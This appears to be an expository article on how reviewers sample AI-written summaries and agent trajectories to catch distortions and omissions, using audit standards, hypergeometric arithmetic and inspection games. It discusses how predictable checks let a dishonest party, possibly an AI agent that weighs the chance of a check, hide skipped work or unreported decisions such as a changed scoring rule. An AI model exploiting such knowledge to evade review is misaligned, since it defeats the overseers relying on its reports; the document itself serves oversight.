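# Sampling strategies for checking AI summaries against their sources

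## What a reviewer checks when working from an AI summary

A spot check of an AI summary compares part of the summary with part of its *source*, the full text or record behind it. Lawyers check machine-written digests of testimony before deciding whether to settle or go to trial, doctors check drafted notes before signing or rewriting them, and evaluators check accounts of what an AI agent did before accepting or rejecting its work. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The source for an agent is a *trajectory*, also called a transcript, which is the complete step-by-step record of the run, including every tool call and its result.

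### Why reviewers read summaries

Reviewers work from summaries mainly because the sources are so long. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a tool for lawyers who work with depositions, the verbatim records of testimony that witnesses give under oath before a trial. A single deposition often runs to hundreds of pages. The records of AI agents can be far longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one run in which an agent researched and wrote a machine-learning paper. The main agent produced 580 outputs and launched 79 sub-agents (helpers that each handle a delegated task), and the run totaled about 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. More computing power produces more transcript without giving the few people qualified to read it any more time.

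The volume of material can also make checking difficult. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation of a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, which returned well over a thousand pages that the investigators found hard to spot-check.

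A reviewer working from a summary relies on a selection made by someone else, often by the system under review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this is a general problem with agent products, because developers build them to determine how their own processing is displayed, and a human in the loop is of little use without an independent view of that processing.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a web browser. It concludes that a list of steps detailed enough to expose errors is too wordy to use, while an outline of the general process can hide mistakes in execution. The remaining compromise is to read the summary and open some of the source, as most reviewers already do.

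### Which summaries, and which parts of the source

A reviewer who opens only some of the source has to decide which summaries to check and, for each one, which parts of its source to open. These two decisions are easy to confuse.

The same amount of reading can tell a reviewer different things, depending on how it is divided among the sources. Farzi and colleagues use a collection of nine depositions of about 3,760 lines each. A lawyer with time to read 3,760 lines could read one deposition in full and trust the other eight summaries without checking them. The lawyer could instead read roughly 418 lines of each deposition, which would partially test all nine summaries, or read a third of each of three depositions.

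A plan's *sampling unit* is the item drawn for checking. It may be a whole document or run, a passage or step, or a claim, which is a single statement in the summary that can be right or wrong by itself. When a claim is drawn, the reviewer sees its *cited span*, the passage or step that the summary gives as support. In the deposition tool, each span has a start and an end, given by page and line. If a step is drawn instead, the reviewer sees that step even if no claim refers to it.

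A sampling plan that counts steps understates the work, sometimes badly, because steps vary enormously in size and can be unreadable on their own. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues examined, sub-agents accounted for 89% of the tokens, an average of well over 100,000 tokens each, so a single step in which the main agent hands over a job may have a book-length record behind it. Wijk and colleagues had trouble interpreting short extracts of agents' reasoning without a lot of the surrounding text.

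Auditors defined much of this vocabulary long ago. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, defines audit sampling as testing fewer than all the items in an account to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. A footnote excludes looking at a few transactions only to learn how the business operates. The same distinction applies to summaries. Reading a few steps to get a sense of a run is sensible, but it doesn't support conclusions about the steps the reviewer didn't read.

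### Distortions, omissions and decisive errors

A *distortion* is a statement in the summary that the source does not support. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed a participant who believed one while using the browsing agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, but the browser showed two.

Distortions can also be partial. Farzi and colleagues describe a summary that values a "life insurance policy" at $10 million. The testimony supports the amount but does not specify life insurance. A reviewer who checks the cited lines only for "$10 million" will confirm the amount but miss the unsupported detail.

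An *omission* is something in the source that matters to the verdict but is absent from the summary. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes decisions that agents make and users never see. For example, an agent might drop incomplete records before an analysis, so the results describe a different population. Or it might switch from scoring answers by exact matching to scoring them by semantic similarity (accepting any answer close enough in meaning), so the score no longer measures what the reader thinks it does. A summary that reports the final score correctly but leaves out the scoring change contains no false sentences. Sun and colleagues accept that such choices may be reasonable, but think the user should get to judge them.

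A *decisive error* is a distortion or omission that would change the reviewer's verdict if the reviewer knew of it. Many distortions and omissions are too minor to do that. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* evaluates two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on 100 hospital visits. The summaries were prone to inventing things and leaving out clinically relevant information, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A low average doesn't rule out a rare error that would send home a patient who should have stayed.

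Whether an error is decisive depends on the question the reviewer is trying to answer. For example, the words "life insurance" are decisive for a lawyer working out whether there is an insurer to pursue, but only a detail for one who just wants to know whether large sums were at stake.

Auditors have a comparable threshold called *tolerable misstatement*, the largest monetary error an account can contain, in combination with errors elsewhere, without making the financial statements materially wrong. Small misstatements can be added up and counted towards that limit, but errors in a summary have no common unit. No number of misquoted timestamps is as serious as one deletion of data that the user had asked the agent to keep.

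### The direction of a check

According to paragraph 17 of AS 2315, an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. This rule matters more for checking summaries than anything about sample sizes.

Suppose a company received goods in December but never recorded the debt to the supplier. An auditor could check every recorded debt against its invoice, find them all in order, and still miss this one, because it isn't on the list. A sample from that list would miss it for the same reason. The auditor has to start from records where the missing debt would have left a trace. The PCAOB suggests payments made after the year's end, because a January payment for December goods points to a debt that should be in the accounts. For unrecorded sales, it suggests starting from the shipping documents.

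Paragraph 11 gives a similar example, in which confirming recorded receivables will not reveal unrecorded ones. It classifies this as *nonsampling risk*, the part of audit risk that does not come from examining only a sample. If a procedure cannot detect an error, the auditor will not find it by applying the same procedure to more items.

The PCAOB's *AU Section 326*, an older standard, describes testing in both directions. To test existence (whether the recorded items are real), the auditor selects from the recorded items and looks for evidence of them. To test completeness (whether the accounts include everything they should), the auditor selects from the evidence and looks for the matching items in the accounts. A 1986 interpretation in the PCAOB's archive calls the starting point of a completeness test a *related population*, a set of records separate from the account that should show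 whether the account is complete.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) requires its auditors to record the direction of a test. Under "Direction of test", the sampling form in the GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2024) has blanks for where the test starts and which documents it leads to. A note in the manual gives the example of a $10,000 payment made after year-end for a debt that should have been included in the year-end records but was not. An auditor who starts from the payment finds a 100 percent misstatement, while one who starts from the recorded debts has no entry to check.

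The same rule applies to summaries with little change. The claims in the summary correspond to the recorded items, and the trajectory corresponds to the shipping documents. To check whether the claims are supported, a reviewer picks a claim from the summary and compares it with the cited span. To check for omissions, the reviewer picks a step from the trajectory and, if it matters to the verdict, looks for it in the summary. A summary can pass either check and fail the other. For example, every claim about an agent's score can match the log even though the summary omits the step where the scoring rule changed.

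The two methods overlap somewhat in the errors they catch. A reviewer who opens the step behind the score may find the new scoring rule there, and so catch an omission while checking a claim. A reviewer who reads steps at large may find one that contradicts a claim. But reading at large works very poorly for claims with no basis in the run, such as a test that the agent never ran, because the reviewer would have to read the whole run to be sure the test was absent. Opening the cited steps shows immediately that they don't support the claim.

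Starting from the source means reading the source itself, which reviewers can easily fail to do when software helps with the reading. The tool that Farzi and colleagues built uses a language model to extract a list of facts from the deposition, then grades each fact as fully present, partially present or missing in the summary. Working from source to summary is the right direction for finding omissions, but the list is another model's selection, so a fact missing from both the list and the summary stays hidden. Pilditch and colleagues describe the same problem with the activity labels that a model assigns to an agent's outputs. In their example, only two of the 580 outputs are labelled as forming hypotheses, and they warn that a missing label is weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

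The trajectory can also have gaps. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed were missing a small amount of the agent's activity, and checking in either direction cannot recover a step missing from the record. The GAO's form also includes a question about what the auditor did to verify that the population is complete and valid before drawing from it.

### Three strategies and a worked example

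Reviewers with limited time have three main ways to choose what to check. *Random sampling* selects units by chance, giving each a known, non-zero probability of selection. *Risk-targeted sampling* selects the units most likely to contain an error, or those where an error would do the most harm, based on a *risk signal* such as a model's low confidence or disagreement from a second model. Checking the cited passages means comparing a claim with the passage cited for it.

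In this example, which uses invented figures, a team has to approve or reject 200 agent runs a week. Each run has 400 steps and a summary of 25 claims, each citing three steps. The team's reviewer reads all the summaries and has time to read 8,000 of the 80,000 steps. Two of the runs contain an error that would make the reviewer reject them if they knew about it, but the reviewer would approve both based on their summaries. The reviewer doesn't know which runs these are or how many there are.

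| | Per run | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 | 200 |
| Steps in the source | 400 | 80,000 |
| Claims in the summary | 25 | 5,000 |
| Cited steps, if no two claims share one | 75 | 15,000 |
| Steps that no claim cites | 325 | 65,000 |
| Steps the reviewer can read | 40 on average | 8,000 |
| Runs with a decisive error | | 2 |

The example treats all steps as equally long, though real steps vary in length. It also doesn't specify whether each decisive error is a distortion or an omission, or whether a reviewer could expose it by checking one step or would need to check several. The chance of catching the error depends heavily on both.

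A reviewer with a budget of 8,000 steps can read 20 of the 200 runs in full, or 40 steps from every run. There are 15,000 cited steps, so even a reviewer who read only those would leave almost half of them unread.

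## How to calculate the chance that a check catches a rare error

The reviewer who can read 8,000 steps could pick 20 of the 200 runs at random and read them in full. Two of the 200 runs contain a decisive error. You can calculate the chance that the sample includes at least one of those two by simple counting, and the same method works for samples of claims, single steps or whole documents.

### Counting the samples that miss

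Call the number of units n, the number of bad units f and the number the reviewer checks b. C(n, b) stands for the number of different sets of b units that someone could pick from n. If the reviewer draws at random and never draws the same unit twice, all of those sets are equally likely. A set misses the errors only if every one of its b members comes from the n − f good units, and C(n − f, b) sets fit that description. Dividing one number by the other gives the chance of missing everything:

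miss = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

The detection rate, the probability that the plan finds an error when one exists, is one minus the probability that the sample contains no errors. The formula for that second probability is the zero case of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement from a collection of two kinds of item. It assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the material opened, so real detection rates will be lower than the calculated ones.

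When f is small, there is a quicker way to calculate the same answer. The reviewer reads 20 runs and leaves 180 unread. The first bad run is unread with probability 180/200. If it is, 179 of the other 199 runs are also unread, so the second bad run is unread with probability 179/199. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 0.81 of missing both, so reading 20 whole runs catches at least one bad run about 19% of the time. The shortcut works because the bad units and the checked units can swap roles in the formula without changing the answer, as Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2007) point out in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*.

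A rougher formula needs no counting. If the sample is a small part of the whole, each draw picks a bad unit with probability close to f/n, and the chance of b misses in a row is about (1 − f/n)^b, which is close to exp(−bf/n). The quantity bf/n is the expected number of bad units in the sample, here 0.2. The approximation gives a miss rate of 0.819, while the exact figure is 0.810. It always overestimates the miss rate, and it becomes inaccurate when the sample includes much of the population. For a sample of 155 runs out of 200, it gives a miss rate of 21%, when the true figure is 5%.

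For very rare errors, a more useful approximation of the miss rate is (1 − b/n)^f, which depends only on the share of runs read, b/n, and the number of bad runs, f. A reviewer who reads a tenth of the runs has about a 19% chance of catching at least one of two bad runs, whether there are 200 runs or 20,000. With a single bad run, the chance is exactly b/n.

Pollsters and auditors often say that the size of the population hardly matters, which is true when the *rate* of errors is fixed. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) compares sampling to taking a handful of well-mixed sand: if a given fraction of the grains is black, the same handful will very probably contain one, however much sand there is. Likewise, about 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one error in any large population with a 1% error rate. But when the *number* of errors is fixed, a larger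 population makes them harder to find. A reviewer whose pile of runs has doubled therefore needs to know whether the number of bad runs has doubled too. If the agent fails at a steady rate, the old number of checks is still enough. If it fails once or twice in some unusual way however many runs there are, the number of checks has to double as well.

### Sampling to find at least one error

*Discovery sampling* means checking enough items to have a stated chance of finding at least one error if there are as many as the checker fears. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describes it in *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)* as a way of looking for contamination in a building. The inspector divides the surfaces into equal cells, decides what share of contaminated cells would matter (say 1%), and calculates how many cells to swab for a 95%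 chance of finding a contaminated one if that share is contaminated.

The planner therefore needs three numbers: how many units there are, the smallest number of bad ones worth finding, and the confidence wanted, written c. The right sample is the smallest b for which the miss rate is no more than 1 − c. A computer finds it by trying successive values. Aslam and his co-authors wanted something that election officials could work out on a pocket calculator when deciding how many precincts to recount by hand. In the notation used here, their recommended formula is

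b = (n − (f − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/f)), rounded up

The formula for the sample size, b, comes from writing the miss rate as a product of f factors, one for each bad unit. The factors differ slightly because the pool shrinks by one each time. Replacing the shrinking pool with its average size, n − (f − 1)/2, makes all the factors equal, so the equation can be solved for b. Aslam and colleagues prove that the result is never too small, and in their tests on populations of up to 10,000 it was never more than one too large.

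If two of a week's 200 runs are bad, the formula gives 199.5 × (1 − √0.05) = 154.9, so the reviewer needs to read 155 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones. Those 155 runs contain 62,000 steps, which would take nearly eight weeks to read.

The same paper lists exact sample sizes for a population of 500, about the number of precincts in a congressional district:

| Bad units among 500 | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
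|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 495 |
| 2 | 388 | 450 |
| 5 | 225 | 300 |
| 10 | 129 | 183 |
| 20 | 69 | 101 |
| 50 | 28 | 42 |
| 100 | 14 | 21 |

Small samples work well at the bottom of this table and hardly at all at the top. Election audits usually fall some way down the table, because a cheat has to corrupt many precincts to change a result. Suppose a candidate wins by 1% in a county with 400 precincts, and nobody would risk altering more than a fifth of the votes in any precinct. Then at least ten precincts must have wrong counts for the outcome to be wrong, and recounting 103 precincts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

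Financial auditors also tend to face higher error rates than the reviewer in the example. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a National Academies report, cites a study in which the median error rate was 2.4% of items across 55 sets of receivables and 15.4% across 26 sets of inventory records. An accounting firm supplied these data sets, which had unusually many errors, so ordinary accounts probably have fewer. At a 2.4% error rate, a sample of 100 items from a large account contains at least one error about 91% of the time.

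In a review of summaries, a single decisive error in one run is enough to make a verdict wrong, so the relevant value of f may well be 1. To have a 95% chance of catching that error, the reviewer then has to read 95% of the material.

This is also why a fixed percentage is a poor way to set the sample size. California required a recount of 1% of precincts when Rivest wrote, and he calculated that a 1% sample gives 95% confidence of finding a bad precinct only when about 300 are bad. Similarly, a team that reads 10% of the runs in the 200-run example reaches 95% confidence only if at least 27 runs are bad.

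There are two further choices to make in a discovery plan, and both affect what the reviewer gets out of it.

The first is what the reviewer does after finding an error. In an election audit, a bad precinct leads to a wider investigation, so finding one is enough. If the reviewer would likewise reopen the whole week's runs, the relevant figure is the chance of catching at least one bad run. If the reviewer would reject only that run and approve the rest, any bad run left unread goes through. When two of the week's 200 runs are bad, reading 20 whole runs catches both only about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching both requires reading 195.

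The reviewer also has to choose whether to tolerate an error in the sample. *Planning*, a chapter in an online guide to audit sampling, gives an example in which an auditor wants to rule out an error rate of 3% in a population of 1,000 items. The auditor needs to sample 94 items if they will accept the population only when the sample has no errors, or 147 if they would still accept it with one error. An error or two can be acceptable in some accounts, but a reviewer seems to have little reason to plan to tolerate a decisive one.

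### Whole runs or scattered steps

Whether checking 40 steps from every run catches the same errors as checking 20 whole runs depends on how much of a run a reviewer must read to notice each error.

Suppose first that the error is visible in only one step. A random sample of 40 steps out of 400 has a 1/10 chance of including that step, so the reviewer misses both bad runs with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and catches at least one about 19% of the time, the same as with whole runs.

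Now suppose a reader can spot the error only by reading two particular steps. Early in the run, the agent sets a data file aside for the final test, and 300 steps later it trains a model on a file with the same name. The chance that 40 random steps from a 400-step run include both is 40/400 × 39/399, or just under 1%, so the chance of catching at least one of the two bad runs this way is about 2%. Reading 20 whole runs still gives a 19% chance of catching at least one.

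Checking randomly chosen steps works better than checking whole runs when a fault shows up in many steps of the same run. If the agent repeats a fault five times in each bad run, and any one of those five steps exposes it, 40 random steps catch at least one of the two bad runs about 65% of the time. Checking whole runs still catches one 19% of the time, because finding the same fault four more times in one run doesn't improve the odds.

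| What exposes the error | 20 whole runs | 40 random steps from every run |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five steps | 19% | 65% |
| One particular step | 19% | 19% |
| Two particular steps together | 19% | 2% |

Plans in between follow the same pattern. Say the reviewer reads a share s of each run opened. Since the budget covers a tenth of all the steps, it stretches to a fraction 0.1/s of the runs. If exposing the error takes k particular steps, a random share s of the run contains all of them with probability of about s^k. Multiplying the two gives the chance of catching any given bad run:

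0.1 × s^(k − 1)

When k = 1, the chance doesn't depend on s, the share of each run that the reviewer reads, so it doesn't matter how the reviewer divides the reading. When k = 2, the chance is proportional to s, so it is best to read whole runs. Reading half of each of 40 runs would catch a given bad run 5% of the time, compared with 10% for whole runs and 1% for scattered steps.

Reading consecutive steps partly solves this problem. A block of 40 steps starting at a random point contains a given pair of neighbouring steps nearly 10% of the time, which brings the detection rate back to about 19%, but it can never contain two steps 300 apart.

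So the reviewer should choose a sampling unit that suits the error. PNNL gives similar advice about swabs: the size of a grid cell should match the area that one swab covers, so that one sample is enough to show whether the cell is clean. For a summary, a good unit contains enough to show whether something is wrong. A single step will often be too small. Wijk and colleagues' trouble with short extracts of agents' reasoning suggests that k is often greater than 1 in practice, although nobody seems to have measured it.

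Scattered reading is still the better plan for a reviewer who mainly fears repeated misconduct, though the benefit of touching every run is easy to overrate. A reviewer who spends the week reading 20 whole runs can give a firm verdict on those 20. One who reads 40 steps of each of the 200 runs gains slightly more confidence in all of them, but not enough for a firm verdict on any.

### What a clean sample shows

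The reviewer who reads 20 whole runs will find nothing wrong in about four weeks out of five. The observed error rate is then zero, and the textbook margin of error is no help, because it is calculated from the estimated spread, which is also zero. Taken literally, a margin of zero would mean the reviewer was certain that the true error rate is zero.

A better question is how high the true rate could be while still leaving a fair chance of a clean sample. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, work this out for small drug trials in which no patient has suffered a particular side effect. If the true rate is r, then b independent patients all escape the side effect with probability (1 − r)^b. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for r gives the exact 95% upper bound:

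r = 1 − 0.05^(1/b)

If 20 runs are all free of errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 13.9%. At any higher rate, 20 runs would all be free of errors less than 5% of the time.

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/b. This is the *rule of three*, which statisticians usually write as 3/n, where n is the sample size. For 20 clean units, the rule gives a bound of 15%, slightly more than the exact figure. For 100 units the bound is 3%, and for 300 it is 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, but also raises the question of how thorough the detection methods were, which the formula does not measure.

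Carter and Woolson allow for other confidence levels too, and their example shows how little can be concluded from a few cases without a failure. Up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of cisplatin, a cancer drug, permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients take it with a new protective treatment and none of them loses any hearing, the investigators can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. That is enough to justify a larger trial, but it doesn't show that the treatment prevents hearing loss. Carter and Woolson also warn against taking the absence of harm in a small study as proof that a therapy is harmless.

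The bound assumes an unlimited supply of runs. With only 200, it tightens slightly, and the hypergeometric formula gives the exact answer. A clean sample of 20 rules out 27 or more bad runs with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out 26. The example has two bad runs, far too few for a sample of this size to distinguish from zero.

The rule of three also gives a quick estimate of how many units to check. In a population of n units with f bad ones, a sample of 3n/f should include about three bad units, which gives 95% confidence of finding at least one. For 400 units with ten bad ones, the rule gives 120 checks, compared with the exact answer of 103. For 200 runs with two bad ones, it gives 300, more than the total number of runs. The rule allows the same unit to be drawn twice, which matters when the sample is a large part of the population. Rivest corrects for the repeats by counting only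 the distinct units such a sample would contain, n × (1 − exp(−3/f)). For the 200 runs, this gives 155.4, close to the exact figure of 155.

### What a pass is worth

A reviewer who has checked part of one summary without finding an error wants to know how likely the whole summary is to be sound. An upper bound on the error rate still doesn't quite answer that question, because "95% confidence" describes how the procedure behaves over many samples.

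Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, address that question directly. In their model a generated text consists of n claims, and it is of one of two kinds. A reliable text has no false or unsupported claims, and an unreliable one has exactly f of them. The checker starts with a probability p that the text is reliable, draws b claims at random, and passes the text if all of them hold up. A reliable text always passes. An unreliable one passes with probability q, which is the miss rate C(n − f, b) / C(n, b) from above. The *predictive value of a pass* is the probability that a text which has passed is reliable, and it follows from Bayes' rule:

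predictive value of a pass = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

If q is the chance that an unreliable text passes the check, a pass multiplies the odds that the text is reliable by 1/q. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by ten if the check catches nine in ten unreliable texts, but raises them by only a ninth if it catches one in ten.

It follows that a fixed number of checks is worth less on a longer text. Each extra true claim makes a random draw less likely to land on a false one, so q rises and the value of a pass falls. Bańka and Chudziak tested this by building artificial texts out of claims from two public collections, FEVEROUS and FEVER. The collections label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. FEVEROUS draws its evidence from both text and tables, and FEVER from text alone. For every setting they assembled 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable sets of claims and simulated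 20 random checks of each set, starting from even odds that a set was reliable. These are the results on FEVEROUS with five claims checked, followed by the number of checks that the formula requires:

| | 10 claims | 80 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims checked | 50% | 6.25% |
| Unreliable sets that pass, two false claims | 0.220 | 0.880 |
| Predictive value of a pass, two false claims | 0.820 | 0.532 |
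| Unreliable sets that pass, five false claims | 0.003 | 0.720 |
| Predictive value of a pass, five false claims | 0.997 | 0.581 |
| Checks needed for a value of 0.8, two false claims | 5 | 40 |
| Checks needed for a value of 0.9, two false claims | 7 | 53 |

With 80 claims, two of them false, a pass raises the checker's confidence that the set is reliable only from 50% to 53%, which hardly justifies the check. But the share of all sets that pass, reliable or not, rises from 61% to 94%, so a manager who watched only the pass rate would mistake the rise for a great improvement.

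More checks helped a little. For 80 claims with five false ones, going from three checks to ten raised the value of a pass from 0.550 to 0.667. The value also declined much less when the number of errors grew in proportion to the text. With a fifth of the claims false at every length, the value of five clean checks fell from 0.819 to 0.761 as the sets grew from 10 claims to 80. As with Rivest's sand, a steady rate of error is easier to sample for than a couple of isolated errors.

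These experiments support the arithmetic but little else. The published labels served as a perfect checker, so the wording of the claims could not affect the results. The experiments amount to drawing marked balls from an urn, which is why the figures on FEVER and FEVEROUS are nearly the same. Bańka and Chudziak state that they did not test human or automatic fact-checkers, or summaries written by a language model, and that real claims differ in importance and their errors can be correlated. They also considered only uniform random draws. If a reviewer drew only from the claims that bear on the verdict, adding a dozen harmless sentences to the summary would not lower the chance of catching an error in those claims.

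The practical advice holds despite these limits because it is based on the formula. Either the number of checks has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of claims, or the summaries have to be short. If a 25-claim summary like those in the example starts with even odds of being reliable, it has to pass 13 checks to raise that probability to 0.8 when an unreliable summary has two false claims, and 19 when it has only one.

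Even odds are a pessimistic starting point, though, and the result depends heavily on the starting probability. In the example, 198 of the 200 runs are sound, so a reviewer who knew that proportion would give each run a 99% chance of being sound before checking it. Suppose an error would be visible in only one of a run's 400 steps, and the reviewer reads 40 steps and finds nothing. The miss rate is 0.9, so the probability that the run is sound rises from 99.0% to 99.1%. Nearly all of that final figure comes from the starting probability.

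Whether 99.1% is good enough depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak give a rule: if approving a sound text brings a gain V and approving an unsound one brings a loss L, approval makes sense only when the predictive value of a pass is at least L/(V + L). A team for which one bad approval cancels the benefit of 199 good ones needs 99.5%. To raise the predictive value from 99% to 99.5%, the reviewer would have to read just over half of every run, but the budget allows only a tenth.

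If a summary's only error is an omission, a check that samples claims from the summary can have a q of 1, in which case a pass doesn't change the probability that the summary is sound.

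## The case for random sampling

A random sample lets a reviewer draw conclusions about runs that nobody has opened. If each of the week's 200 runs has a one in ten chance of selection, each sampled run represents ten. A reviewer who reads 20 runs and finds one bad one can estimate that about ten of the 200 are bad. This estimate is very rough, since the reviewer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 42 runs are bad, but the reviewer can calculate that uncertainty because the sample is random.

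The chances of selection don't have to be equal, as long as the reviewer knows them. Suppose long runs have a one in five chance and short runs one in twenty. Each bad long run in the sample then counts as five, and each bad short run as twenty.

Now suppose the reviewer picks the 20 runs with the oddest summaries and again finds one bad run. This may be a better way to find errors, but it gives no estimate of how many of the other 180 runs are bad, because those runs had no chance of selection.

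Under the Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2009), auditors could extend a sample's result only to the group of items it was drawn from. This edition conformed to the international standard and was in force until 2021. In the board's example, 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value. An auditor who samples only from those items can reach a conclusion about that 90%, but needs other evidence about the remaining 10% unless it is too small to matter.

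The PCAOB faced the same problem in its inspections of audit firms' work. Whitehouse (2015) reported that the board was considering randomly selecting some of the audits it inspects. Its chairman, James Doty, asked whether this would help the board infer how widespread audit deficiencies were.

Random sampling can also find kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. A reviewer who searches for failed commands and low confidence scores will probably not open the step where an agent changes its scoring rule, because nothing about that step looks like a failure. A random draw is as likely to include it as any other step. Once the reviewer has found one such error, they can look for more. The AUASB describes auditors who notice that several errors share a feature, such as a location or a period, and then test every item with that feature. But a random sample is likely to find a new kind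 of error only if that error is fairly common. If it affects 20 of the 200 runs, a random sample of 20 runs has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If it affects two, the chance is 19%.

### Inspection games

Random sampling also helps when someone might put errors where the reviewer won't look. If a reviewer always opens the last ten steps of a run, a dishonest party can make sure those steps are clean. They can't do this if the steps are drawn at random afterward, because nobody knows in advance which ones will be checked.

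Game theorists call this situation an *inspection game*. An inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, follows rules it could gain by breaking. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the subject to studies of arms control in the 1960s and survey later applications in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

Suppose a contractor supplies the 200 runs and their summaries. On any run, the contractor can save $500 by skipping some of the work and hiding this in the summary. If the reviewer catches it, the contractor loses $2,000. Reading a run costs the reviewer's team $100, and approving a dishonest run costs it $5,000. For now, assume that a reviewer who reads a dishonest run always catches the cheating and avoids the loss. These are the payoffs for each run, compared with an honest run that nobody reads:

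| | Contractor is honest | Contractor cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads the run | Team −$100, contractor $0 | Team −$100, contractor −$2,000 |
| Reviewer skips the run | Team $0, contractor $0 | Team −$5,000, contractor +$500 |

If the reviewer reads each run with probability x, the contractor's expected payoff from cheating on one is

(1 − x) × $500 − x × $2,000

Honesty pays $0, so cheating stops paying when this expression falls below zero, which happens when x is greater than 500/2,500, or 20%. In general, the threshold is

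x = gain / (gain + penalty)

Avenhaus (2004) gives the same condition in *Applications of Inspection Games* for a state that has signed an arms control treaty, and also applies the idea to ticket checks on public transport. A fare dodger saves the fare if no inspector comes and loses the fine minus the fare if one does. The threshold is therefore the fare divided by the fine.

In the contractor example, the reviewer would need to read 40 of the 200 runs to deter cheating, but only has time for 20. At that 10% checking rate, the contractor makes an average of $250 on each dishonest run. The team could instead raise the penalty, since a 10% chance of detection deters cheating if the penalty is more than nine times the gain, which here means more than $4,500.

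The reviewer may also read a dishonest run and miss the cheating. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models this by giving each inspection a probability of catching the violator. If the reviewer recognises only half of the cheating in the runs they open, the probability of detection is half the checking rate, so the threshold doubles to 40% of the runs. Keeping the checking rate at 10% would then require a penalty of more than $9,500.

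Heavy penalties make mistaken accusations more harmful. In Avenhaus's treaty model, once false alarms are possible, the state no longer has a reason to comply all the time unless the inspector commits to a checking plan and credibly announces it.

Deterrence can work even when the chance of detection is low. Rivest assumes that an adversary will corrupt as few items as possible, which is the hardest case for a sample to detect. A contractor who cheats on one of the 200 runs has a 90% chance of getting away with it if the reviewer reads 20 of them. With a large enough penalty, a 10% chance of getting caught is enough to keep the contractor honest.

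### Announcing the rate and hiding the draw

If the reviewer doesn't commit to a checking rate, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. The contractor would be honest if the reviewer read every run, but then the reviewer would have no reason to keep reading, and if the reviewer read none, the contractor would cheat on every run. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, both choose at random. The reviewer reads 20% of the runs, which leaves the contractor indifferent between honesty and cheating. The contractor cheats on 2% of them, because the $100 cost of reading a run then equals the expected loss from skipping it, 2% of $5,000. The team's average cost is $100 per run.

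The team does much better by announcing the rate and sticking to it. If the reviewer commits to reading slightly more than 20% of the runs, the contractor has no reason to cheat on any, and the team's average cost falls to just over $20 per run. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*. The contractor has to believe the commitment, because a reviewer who keeps finding honest runs will be tempted to stop reading them.

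The rate should be public, but the choice of runs should stay secret until the work is done. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game in which the inspectee can count the inspector's visits and therefore knows when none are left. Suppose there are two runs, the reviewer can read only one, and the penalty is four times the gain, as in the contractor example. If the reviewer draws one of the two after both have arrived, each has a 50% chance of selection, and the contractor can expect to lose money by cheating. If the contractor sees whether the reviewer read the first run before starting the second, the reviewer should, by von Stengel's formula, read the first with a probability of only 1/6 and otherwise save the reading for the second, because using it on the first leaves the contractor free to cheat on the second. Even with this best schedule, a contractor who plans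 to cheat once can expect to gain about $83.

Checks can be predictable in other ways. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the transport association's ticket inspectors, although Avenhaus's model predicts that fines should cover the full cost. The actual checking rate was close to the one the model recommends. Avenhaus suggests that the shortfall arose partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

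### Who responds to the risk of detection

These results apply only to a party that responds to the chance of getting caught, such as a contractor paid for each approved run. An AI agent might also respond if its training penalised cheating that reviewers discovered, or if it considers the likelihood of a check while it works. A summariser that honestly misreads a log makes the same mistakes whether the reviewer reads 10% of the runs or none, so random checks can measure its error rate but can't deter its errors.

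Avenhaus also considers honest mistakes, such as passengers leaving their monthly tickets at home, and reports that including them doesn't significantly change the results of the ticket model. Honest mistakes may matter much more in AI summaries, where they could account for most errors. If they do, the game describes only a small part of the reviewer's problem.

Arms control officials have criticised this kind of analysis for assuming that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that to show that compliance is a state's best choice, you have to work out what it would gain by cheating. A team can set its checking rate by the same reasoning without suspecting its contractor of anything.

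### Why haphazard picking is not random

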